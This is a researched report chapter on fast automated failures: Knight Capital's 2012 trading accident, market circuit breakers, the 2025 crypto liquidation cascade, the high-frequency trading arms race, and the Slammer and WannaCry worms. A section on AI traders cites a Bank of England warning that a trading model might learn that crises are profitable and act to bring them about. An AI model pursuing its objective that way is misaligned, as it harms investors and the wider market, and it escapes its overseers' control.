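Knight had some reason to hesitate. Cendrowski (2012), in *Why Knight won't be the only one*, points out that most high-frequency traders can switch off as soon as they sense trouble, whereas the rules require market makers to stay open unless there is a major error. Cutting Knight off from the market would also have stranded many customers. Disconnecting only the router, which accounted for about 1% of US share trading, would have caused far less disruption, but for much of the morning the staff did not know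 that the router was causing the problem.

Accounts differ on who stopped the trading. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) reports that Knight disabled the program by 10:15, while the Journal's sources said the NYSE called several times and then decided to shut the firm off. Both may be right, because the router sent orders to several venues and the NYSE could block only those that came to its own markets.

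### Trades that could not be undone

Knight's loss became irreversible trade by trade, because almost every trade was final as soon as it went through. NYSE Euronext, the parent company of the New York Stock Exchange, cancelled only trades at prices at least 30% away from the opening price, which affected six of the 140 securities it reviewed. Regulators had tightened the rules on cancellation after the Flash Crash, because market makers said they had stopped trading when they didn't know which trades would stand. Knight wanted more of its trades cancelled, but the SEC held to those rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012).

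By the time the orders stopped, Knight had accidentally accumulated about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its trading had pushed up the prices of shares it was buying and pushed down the prices of those it was selling, so it could expect to lose money when it reversed the trades. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

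Knight Capital Group (2012) later put the pre-tax loss at $461.1 million, about 7% of the value of the positions. The loss exceeded the firm's second-quarter revenue of $289 million (The New York Times, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, 2012). Five days after the accident, a group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million in exchange for most of the company.

### A limit that blocks and a limit that informs

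The $2 million limit on Knight's 33 Account shows that a limit's usefulness depends on what happens when a position reaches it. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. If they had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, and the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

The pace was probably slower at first, since trading volume took several minutes to build. But even at a tenth of the average rate, the account would have reached $2 million in about eight seconds.

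If a position limit only triggers a warning, the position keeps growing until somebody understands the warning and acts on it, whereas a limit that blocks further orders keeps the position near the limit however long people take. The table assumes that Knight's position grew at a steady pace and that Knight lost 7% on it, whatever its size.

| When the orders stop | Unwanted position | Loss at 7% |
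| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatically, at the $2 million limit | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| After 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| After 5 minutes | $739 million | $52 million |
| After 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $466 million |

The losses in the upper rows are probably too high, because a smaller position would have moved prices less. But even if someone had stopped the router within a minute, which would have been remarkably fast, the position would already have reached 74 times the limit.

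The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was fully in force well before August 2012. It requires a broker that trades directly on an exchange to have automatic controls that check orders before they leave the firm. The controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset credit or capital threshold, as well as orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they seem to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

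In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC rejected some firms' request to measure their exposure by completed trades instead of by orders sent. It reasoned that a fast program can commit a firm to far more than it can afford before the first reports of trades come back. The SEC did let firms discount orders that were unlikely to result in a trade, and it suggested early warnings in addition to blocking orders.

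In a January 2010 proposal of the same name, the SEC's staff had worked through a hypothetical accident much like Knight's. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If people take two minutes to detect the problem, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The proposal also describes the broker Southwest Securities, which reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million in 2009 after a smaller firm that traded through it went far beyond its credit limits. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but Southwest could not respond in time, and the smaller firm kept trading until the close. Southwest's difficulty was in responding, so a faster alert might have changed little.

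Knight had some blocking controls. It could automatically shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups when they lost too much. The router capped how far an order's price could stray from the market, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. The 33 Account had a limit, but Knight had no automatic control tied to the firm's overall capital to connect it to.

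The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Such a check could have caught the fault sooner than a dollar threshold. If it had blocked child orders once they exceeded the size of the customer's order, it could have stopped Power Peg on the first order, before the position reached any limit.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices at the market open and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without considering whether others could also send erroneous orders. In assessing the firm against the new rule, its compliance department had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

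Limits that block bad orders also reject some good ones. Brokers told the SEC that a duplicate filter might turn away customers who meant to place the same order twice. On 6 May 2010, preset limits had helped drive buyers out of a falling market. A hard stop at $2 million might have been too tight for an account that also held ordinary mismatches, and the SEC faulted Knight for not tying the account to a firm-wide threshold. If that threshold had been $200 million, the software would have blocked further orders after about 81 seconds at the average pace, with a loss of roughly $14 million.

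Setting the threshold is still a problem. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary of findings by the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds for these checks. If a firm sets its threshold higher than it can afford to lose, the software can work correctly and still let through enough orders to ruin the firm.

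## Trading halts and the race for speed

A limit at one broker cannot stop a fall in which hundreds of firms are selling at once. Exchanges therefore halt trading in one share, or in all of them, so that people can find out what has happened before trading resumes. Few other fields have so deliberately restored time for people to respond to an automated process, and exchanges have changed their rules often enough to provide some evidence of which halts help.

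### How US halts work

US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow lost 22.6% in a day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the SEC's request, traces the breakers' history. The early triggers were set in points, so as the index rose, a smaller percentage fall could trip them. When they first tripped, on 27 October 1997, the Dow had fallen only 4.54%. Trading stopped at 2:36 pm and resumed half an hour later. The Dow then lost another 200 points, and at 3:30 the second trigger closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. The exchanges raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high to halt trading during the Flash Crash, and in 2012 they settled on the present levels.

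A second safeguard, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers single shares. The SEC approved it in 2012, and it replaced the trial halts that followed the Flash Crash. *Stock market circuit breakers* and the LULD Plan give the current rules:

| Safeguard | What sets it off | How long trading stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market-wide, Level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close, before 3:25 pm | 15 minutes |
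| Market-wide, Level 2 | Down 13%, before 3:25 pm | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, Level 3 | Down 20%, at any time | Rest of the day |
| Price band, larger companies' shares above $3 | 5% from the recent average price, for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Price band, most other shares above $3 | 10% from the recent average price, for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |

Cheaper shares have wider bands, and many bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

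Under the price bands, if a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes, no exchange may trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the cheapest offer to sell drops to $23.75, a 15-second clock starts. Trading continues if buyers take the offer or the seller cancels it in that time. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five.

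Fifteen seconds is a long time for trading software but very little for a person. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), prices reached a band 97,195 times in 2025, and only about 11% of those cases led to pauses. So the market usually corrects itself at machine speed, and people get five minutes to respond only when it doesn't.

Because the band follows a five-minute average, it reacts to how fast a share falls, not how far. If a share falls steadily and trades evenly, the average is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier, so the share has to lose about 2% a minute to get 5% below the average. A share that loses 1% a minute for half an hour may never set off a pause.

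The market-wide halt is automatic for shares. A computer checks the index every second, and a breach stops trading in more than 9,000 securities. In March 2020, however, people still had to relay the halt to the futures market. The New York exchange opened a conference call as the index neared a 7% drop, and CME staff halted futures by hand when they heard the announcement. This took them about a minute, even though they were already on the call and knew a halt was coming, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that time.

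### August 2015, January 2016 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015 US shares opened sharply lower after a sell-off in China. The S&P 500 fell by less than 6%, too little to halt the whole market. But Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reports that the price bands set off more than 1,000 pauses in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds whose own shares trade like a company's. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that the products accounted for about 85% of the day's halts. Some appeared to trade far below the value of the shares they held.

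Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they can't do this safely when some of the holdings have not opened or are halted. Halting each security separately therefore weakened the arbitrage that would have corrected fund prices. SEC staff also blamed market orders for adding to the selling.

A pause of fixed length can also end before buyers have returned. By March 2020, two exchanges had rules that prolonged the reopening auction if it would otherwise produce an extreme price, but Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds covered by these rules were less likely to be paused again within half an hour, though the funds on each exchange may have differed in other ways. Nasdaq has since adopted the rule too.

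China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the first halt came at about 1:13 pm, according to the CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016), and prices plunged again when trading resumed. DW's *China shares trade suspended* reports that on 7 January the index reached the 7% limit one minute after the first halt ended. The market closed less than half an hour after it opened, including the 15-minute halt.

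The regulator withdrew the circuit breaker that evening. It said the mechanism had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman who denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive.

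The Chinese design closely resembled the one US exchanges had given up after October 1997. In both, the second trigger was less than three percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. An investor who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so quickly.

The present US triggers are six and seven points apart. They tripped for the first time in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and only Level 1 did so:

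| Date | Level 1 halt | Day's lowest point | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-to-second price volatility also fell after reopening, to levels typical of other days that spring. But the group consisted of exchanges judging their own safeguard, with advice from trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu. Three of the four halts came just after the opening, when trading is usually most volatile, so the market would probably have become calmer on those days anyway.

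*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. It compares price changes around the halts and finds that shares were more volatile immediately after reopening, with a wider gap between buying and selling prices. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, as they should if the problem is that buyers need time to arrive. The World Federation of Exchanges also reports favourable results in its paper *Circuit breakers and market quality*, though as the exchanges' industry group it has an interest in the findings.

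Index futures had hit their overnight limit before the three morning halts, so traders already knew that prices would fall. Traders in South Korea also had warning on 6 November 2026, when the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes from 9:03 am after an 8% fall that followed a rout on Wall Street. According to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), it was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. In such cases the halt gives people more time to respond but doesn't help them detect the problem sooner.

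### Do halts attract the falls they are meant to stop?

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes, and so trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this behaviour, known as the magnet effect. In the model, volatility rises as the price approaches the threshold, and the market becomes more likely to reach that level than it would be without a threshold.

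The one-minute fall of 7 January 2016 looks like the clearest real example, but Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. An advisory subcommittee to the SEC still took the Chinese evidence seriously enough to suggest that year that the first US trigger return to 10%.

The MWCB Working Group rejected the idea of a magnet effect after March 2020. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. Those two days are fair evidence against a strong pull. The group also argued that prices were not specially drawn to 7%, because they fell further after each halt. This argument is less convincing, because the magnet effect concerns the minutes before a halt.

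We can't use three of the four halts to judge whether traders rush to sell when they expect a halt, because the index had fallen 7% within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March within about a second. Traders had time to see a halt coming only on 18 March, when the market slid for over two hours beforehand. In the last few minutes before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January's level for most groups of securities, so there was little sign of a rush in that measure. One afternoon is limited evidence, but together with China's experience it suggests that halts are dangerous mainly when the triggers are close together and the second closes the market for a long time.

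### Markets that do not stop

US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading, from 9 pm to 4 am, on 6 December 2026. Overnight trading on private venues made up 0.8% of volume in the second quarter, and analysts expect larger price swings at night than during the day, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

The safeguards for these hours are looser. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands 20% above and below the evening's reference prices, with extra room for low-priced shares, and keeps them fixed all night. Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches a band. The share's main exchange may choose to halt trading, and the halt then lasts until the night session ends. The SEC calls this a first step, modelled on what private venues already do, and expects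 the exchanges to propose permanent rules once they have data. Until then, a share could lose almost a fifth of its value in seconds, while few people are watching, and no rule would require a pause.

Crypto exchanges operate around the clock and close customers' positions automatically. Many customers use mostly borrowed money to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position loses the whole stake if the price falls 10%. Shortly before that point, the exchange's software sells the position. The sale pushes the price down further, and the next trader's stake runs out.

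On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods at about 20:50 UTC, less than an hour after US share trading had closed for the weekend. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, said prices on its platform hit their low between 21:20 and 21:21. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, affecting over 1.6 million traders, and warned the true figure was probably higher because Binance published at most one such order per second. Amberdata, another data firm, found that $3.21 billion of this came in a single minute, or about $53 million a second.

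Some exchanges could not sell the failed positions at prices that covered the losses. Their software then closed other traders' profitable positions on the opposite side of the market, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. Someone who had bet on a fall to protect coins they owned could lose that protection during the crash.

USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance but held up much better elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own prices, so customers who had pledged the token also lost positions. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation for this and two similar failures. It denied that these failures had caused the crash, noting that the severe drop in the tokens involved came after 21:36, a quarter of an hour after the market's low. The timing supports that denial, but it does not justify how Binance valued collateral.

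Customers had about half an hour between the announcement and the low, enough to add collateral if they were awake and watching. Once the forced selling began, nobody could have kept up with it. A halt might have given customers time to add money and buyers time to return. But no authority could halt all the crypto exchanges at once, and an exchange that stopped alone would have been stuck with its customers' losing positions while prices kept falling elsewhere.

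### Why firms do not slow down

A trading firm that disliked these risks could run its own software more slowly, but Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) explain in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* why it would lose money by doing so. They compared the E-Mini with a fund that tracks the same index, using millisecond-level records from 2005 to 2011. The two prices moved almost perfectly together over an hour, but their correlation was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and below 0.01 over one millisecond. Whenever one price moves first, the other is briefly out of date, and the fastest trader can profit from the difference.

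In 2005 the median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds, and by 2011 it lasted 7. The three economists put the total profit at around $75 million a year for this one pair of products. Competition had made the winners faster but had hardly changed the profit per contract, so firms always had a reason to spend more on speed. One company had spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

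Their model shows who pays. Suppose N equally fast firms watch the same news, and one of them has an offer on the exchange. When the news makes that offer out of date, its owner sends a message to cancel it, and the other N − 1 firms send orders to trade against it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the owner loses the race with probability

(N − 1) ÷ N

With ten firms, that is nine times in ten. The owner protects itself by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors bear the cost. All the firms would gain by agreeing to stop spending on speed, but any one of them could then profit by breaking the agreement.

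They attribute this to exchanges processing orders continuously, in order of arrival. They propose that exchanges instead collect orders over a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A firm with a speed advantage of δ would then benefit only if the news arrived in the last δ of an interval of length τ, which is a fraction δ ÷ τ of cases. With an advantage of 0.1 milliseconds and an auction every 100 milliseconds, that is one case in a thousand. In the other 999, rivals would also see the news before the auction and have to compete on price.

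Later evidence suggests the race for speed continued. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) obtained the London Stock Exchange's message records, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary data leave out. They found about one race a minute in each large British share. Most lasted millionths of a second, and together the races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume.

Exchanges sell fast data feeds and space for servers next to their own, so they have had little reason to adopt the auctions. In March 2020, Taiwan's exchange replaced auctions every few seconds with continuous trading. The auctions would also do little for human supervisors. A tenth of a second between auctions is long enough to make a faster cable nearly worthless, but a person needs several times as long just to react.

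### Price spikes too brief to see

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) looked for price moves that began and ended before a person could respond. They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They defined spikes the same way for rising prices. In US share data from 2006 to early 2011, they found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day.

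These events became much more common at durations below about a second. For comparison, Johnson and his colleagues note that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in check. They concluded that markets enter a different regime at these speeds, in which crowds of algorithms with similar strategies interact and people no longer take part. They also found that the events clustered around the financial crisis of 2008.

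The count is more convincing than the explanation. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, traced most of the events they studied to a type of order that trades through all the offers on one exchange, even if other exchanges have better prices. One large order of this kind can produce ten downward ticks in a fraction of a second without a crowd of algorithms. The link with 2008 is also weak evidence, because more price moves will exceed a fixed threshold of 0.8% whenever markets are turbulent.

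In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, Brogaard and colleagues (2018) found that fast traders usually bought during sharp falls in a single share, which cushioned the falls. When several shares moved sharply at once, these traders tended to stop cushioning the moves. This fits the Flash Crash, in which many firms reached their risk limits at the same time.

Most of these spikes probably did little harm beyond a bad price for whoever was trading at that instant. A 0.8% move is far too small to reach a price band. People can only set rules before events this short and study the records afterwards.

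### What officials say about AI traders

Most of the software in these episodes followed fixed rules written by people, but central banks have begun to ask what happens when trading systems learn their own. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025), in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, warned that firms relying on similar models or data could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also said that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, without anyone intending it.

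This warning concerns the future more than current practice. A 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. The International Monetary Fund nevertheless advised in October 2024 that authorities review circuit breakers and collateral rules with AI trading in mind. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach and asked them to run stress tests for an AI-driven market shock.

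Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. In a crisis, each bank or fund has to decide whether to keep lending and buying or to get out before the others. Human managers may take days to decide, which gives officials time to call them, gather information and arrange support. AI systems could decide almost at once. They may calm the market faster than people would if they conclude that others will stay, but if they conclude that others will run, the authorities may not have time to meet.

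The two economists therefore want central banks to have their own AI systems, direct data links to private firms' AI systems, and emergency lending that starts automatically when preset conditions are met. Automatic lending would remove the wait for a committee, but it would commit public money before any official had established what was wrong. Officials would have to choose the conditions in calm times, and private firms' systems could learn to exploit them.

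## The Slammer and WannaCry worms

An exchange can halt trading in a share because the orders pass through its own computers. Nobody has that control over the internet, so thousands of organisations have to respond separately when a worm spreads across it. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help, using a security flaw in widely used software. Each copy looks for more machines to infect, so the infection grows by doubling. Slammer in 2003 and WannaCry in 2017 both used flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. People could do nothing to slow Slammer's spread, but one researcher switched off WannaCry's most harmful function within hours.

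### The forecast

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 web servers in about 14 hours. The number of infected machines doubled roughly every 37 minutes at first. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, used the data from that outbreak to work out how much faster a worm could be. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, and K the number of victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. The infected share then grows at the rate

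da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

While a is small, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ K, or about 0.69 ÷ K. As a rises, the factor 1 − a slows the growth because more attempts reach machines that already have the worm.

They then simulated how faster worms would spread among 300,000 vulnerable machines. One that searched ten times as fast as a worm like Code Red infected nearly all of them in under an hour, and a more efficient design took about 15 minutes. They estimated that the fastest design they could think of would need only tens of seconds, too little time for people to respond. They called for a public body, modelled on the US Center for Disease Control, to deal with worms. After Slammer, the columnist Bradner (2003) wrote that some readers had been sceptical but that the three had been "more than vindicated".

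### Slammer in January 2003

Slammer began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, when it was about half past midnight in New York. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed its growth largely from traffic sent to unused internet addresses, where no legitimate messages should arrive. In their first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), they estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. They counted about 75,000 infected machines in the first half hour.

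That doubling time can be roughly calculated from the worm's scanning rate and the number of vulnerable machines. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and each copy of Slammer tried an average of 4,000 random addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, a copy would find one about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of 10 seconds. The measured 8.5 seconds would fit about 88,000 vulnerable machines. That is plausible, because Moore and his colleagues considered 75,000 a minimum, and one of them, Stefan Savage, later put the number at about 100,000 in his lecture slides.

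The doubling formula from the first section gives the time that an alarm would have left. Take the point of no return to be the moment when half the vulnerable machines have the worm. An alarm that goes off at one machine in a thousand leaves

8.5 × log2(0.5 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 76 seconds

The one-in-a-thousand alarm would have gone off at about 75 infected machines. An alarm ten times as sensitive would have gone off at seven or eight, leaving only 28 more seconds to respond. Even an alarm at the first infection, the earliest possible, would have left just over two minutes. With Code Red's doubling time, the one-in-a-thousand alarm would have left five and a half hours, and the one ten times as sensitive would have left two more hours.

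Real growth was slower. The shrinking supply of uninfected machines stretches the 76 seconds to about 85, and the worm then ran out of network capacity. After about three minutes, its copies were trying more than 55 million addresses a second, and many links could carry no more. New copies had to share those links with old ones, and some networks failed. According to the equation, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90% of vulnerable machines in less than three minutes without this congestion. The actual time is uncertain because the monitors could not time each infection, but it was at most ten minutes. Congestion therefore delayed the worm by about seven minutes at most, and it also blocked legitimate traffic.

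Slammer did damage mostly by making infected machines flood their own organisations' connections. It contained no code to destroy or steal anything. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, data-entry terminals stopped working at the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled flights.

Within an hour, many network operators had set up filters to block the worm's messages. The filters controlled the flood of traffic but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first filter was in place. Slammer was also unusually simple to filter, because its messages were easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues warn that if the messages had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

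Slammer's traffic also made the worm easy to notice. By one estimate, if it had stopped searching for new targets after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

Administrators had far more time to act before the outbreak than during it. Microsoft had released a patch, a software update that closed the flaw, in July 2002. Administrators then had six months to install it and protect their servers from Slammer, much as Knight Capital had time to fix its eighth server before the market opened.

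### WannaCry in May 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. On Friday 12 May 2017 it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, on how the attack affected the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, was off work that week. He came home from lunch to find reports of infected NHS systems across the country, as he recounts in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). He ran a copy of WannaCry on an isolated machine, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and promptly registered the address. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand other addresses in the past year, because infected machines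 would then contact his server and he could count them.

Hutchins did not yet know that this address worked as a kill switch. WannaCry tried to reach it before encrypting any files and quit if it got an answer. He later concluded that the worm's makers had meant this check to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer every request, even for addresses that do not exist. Once he owned the address, every copy of the worm that could reach it got an answer and quit.

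| UK time, 12 May | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 9:00 am | WannaCry begins to spread |
| Late morning | The first NHS trusts report problems |
| 1:06 pm | NHS England's emergency team receives its first report |
| Soon after 2:30 pm | Hutchins registers the address |
| 4:00 pm | NHS England declares a major incident |
| 6:23 pm | Hutchins asks an employee to examine how WannaCry uses the address |
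| 6:45 pm | NHS England takes charge of the response |

The auditors say the WannaCry kill switch was activated in the evening, probably because that is when the news got out. According to Hutchins, the web address that acted as the kill switch was stopping the worm well before anyone understood what it did.

Hutchins had acted without a diagnosis, as Knight's technicians did when they made their problem worse. For a few minutes he feared he had made the attack worse too, because his employee at first told him that registering the address had triggered the encryption. He checked by running WannaCry with the address reachable and then with it blocked, and it encrypted his test files only when the address was blocked.

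Registering the address so late could still work because WannaCry checked it just before encrypting a computer's files, and the damage became irreversible only with encryption. All copies checked the same address, so a single registration protected machines around the world without their owners doing anything. Against Slammer, each network had to install its own filter. WannaCry was also still reaching new machines in the afternoon, whereas Slammer had nearly run out of new machines to infect within ten minutes.

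The registration could not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted. In England, the worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that the NHS had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in two regions, and NHS England believes this is partly because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day. Another 21 trusts had systems that tried to contact the address, but their staff were not locked out of any devices. The kill switch may have protected some of these trusts, while others may have contacted the address only because they were investigating the attack.

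Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because they hadn't received central advice in time. With email down, national bodies had trouble reaching them, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally. More than five and a half hours passed between the first report to NHS England and the decision that it would lead the response.

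As with Slammer, a patch already existed, which Microsoft had issued in March. Eight weeks before the attack, and again two weeks before, the NHS's technology agency had asked trusts to install it. The National Audit Office found that the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had done so.

The kill switch depended on a mistake by the attackers, and MalwareTech warned the next day that they could remove the check and try again. According to Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017), a security company found a version that used a different address on 15 May, and its researchers registered that address too. Registering the original address stopped the worm from encrypting files but not from copying itself. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), which argues that attacks were automated long before AI, Hutchins writes that WannaCry is still spreading and cites an estimate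 that it has reached 3 to 16 million computers. If that is right, it encrypted the files on about 1% to 7% of them.

### How fast and how widespread containment must be

Most worms have no such switch, and patching is too slow once an outbreak has begun. After Code Red, it took 16 days for the owners of most infected machines to fix the flaw. Researchers therefore studied containment, in which software blocks traffic between infected and healthy machines while people prepare a repair.

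In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine making ten attempts a second to spread. They counted a defence as fully effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept the infection to 1% of those machines after 24 hours. To meet that standard, a system that blocked infected machines one by one had to react to each within 20 minutes. A system that recognised the worm's messages had two hours, because a single detection let it block every later copy.

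The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's speed. An infected machine making ten attempts a second takes about 20 minutes on average to find a victim. If the defence blocks the machine sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson call this limit the epidemic threshold in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (2004).

Faster worms leave much less time to react. Against a worm making 1,000 attempts a second, even a system that recognised the worm's messages and blocked them everywhere had only about two minutes. Slammer made four times as many attempts a second but had about a fifth as many machines to find, so the time would be similar.

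Even filters that react instantly can fail to contain a worm if they leave some paths uncovered. In the simulations, filters at the 100 largest internet providers covered 99.7% of the paths between vulnerable machines. But a worm making 100 attempts a second infected at least 18% of those machines within a day, however quickly the filters reacted, because it kept spreading along the other 0.3%. The location of the filters also mattered. Filters around half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 of them, could not limit even the Code Red-like worm to 10% of vulnerable machines. These results come from a model of the 2001 internet, but getting so many independent companies to install the same filters and trust them to act automatically would have been difficult in practice.

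A defence can also limit what an infected machine does to others. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to those it has contacted recently. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a program built at Hewlett-Packard that uses this difference. The program lets a computer connect freely to the last five machines it contacted. Connections to any others wait in a queue, which releases one destination a second. If the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all new connections.

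In their tests, the throttle stopped Slammer after 0.02 seconds and Nimda, a worm from 2001, after a quarter of a second. A false alarm usually does little harm, since the program only delays a few unusual connections. HP later sold the throttle as part of a $149 add-on for its servers, according to CRN's *HP Software Strangles Worms*. The software isolated a suspect machine and alerted an administrator, who could investigate without the worm spreading from it.

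The throttle protects other machines from the one it runs on, so its value depends on how many owners install it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 computers, and without throttles it infected all of them in about 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the computers made little difference to the spread. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached only about half the computers in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it did not spread. Network traffic fell more steadily, by about a quarter when a quarter of the computers had throttles and by over half when half did. Partial coverage would therefore have helped more against congestion like Slammer's than against infection.

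Weaver and colleagues pointed out that a worm could disable a throttle on the computer it had infected, and proposed building the throttle into network equipment instead. Their design could stop a computer searching for new targets after fewer than ten attempts. They tested it on traffic recorded at the internet connection of an organisation with 6,000 computers, but had no recordings of the internal traffic it would have to control.

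They also worried about worms slow enough to stay under the limit. In one of their examples, an organisation with 256 vulnerable machines allows each computer one new connection a second. A worm that keeps to that rate still doubles every 8.5 minutes and infects the whole organisation in less than two hours. If the limit is one connection a minute, the worm doubles every 8.5 hours, which they judged slow enough for people to notice the outbreak and act.

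## AI-assisted intrusions in 2025 and 2026

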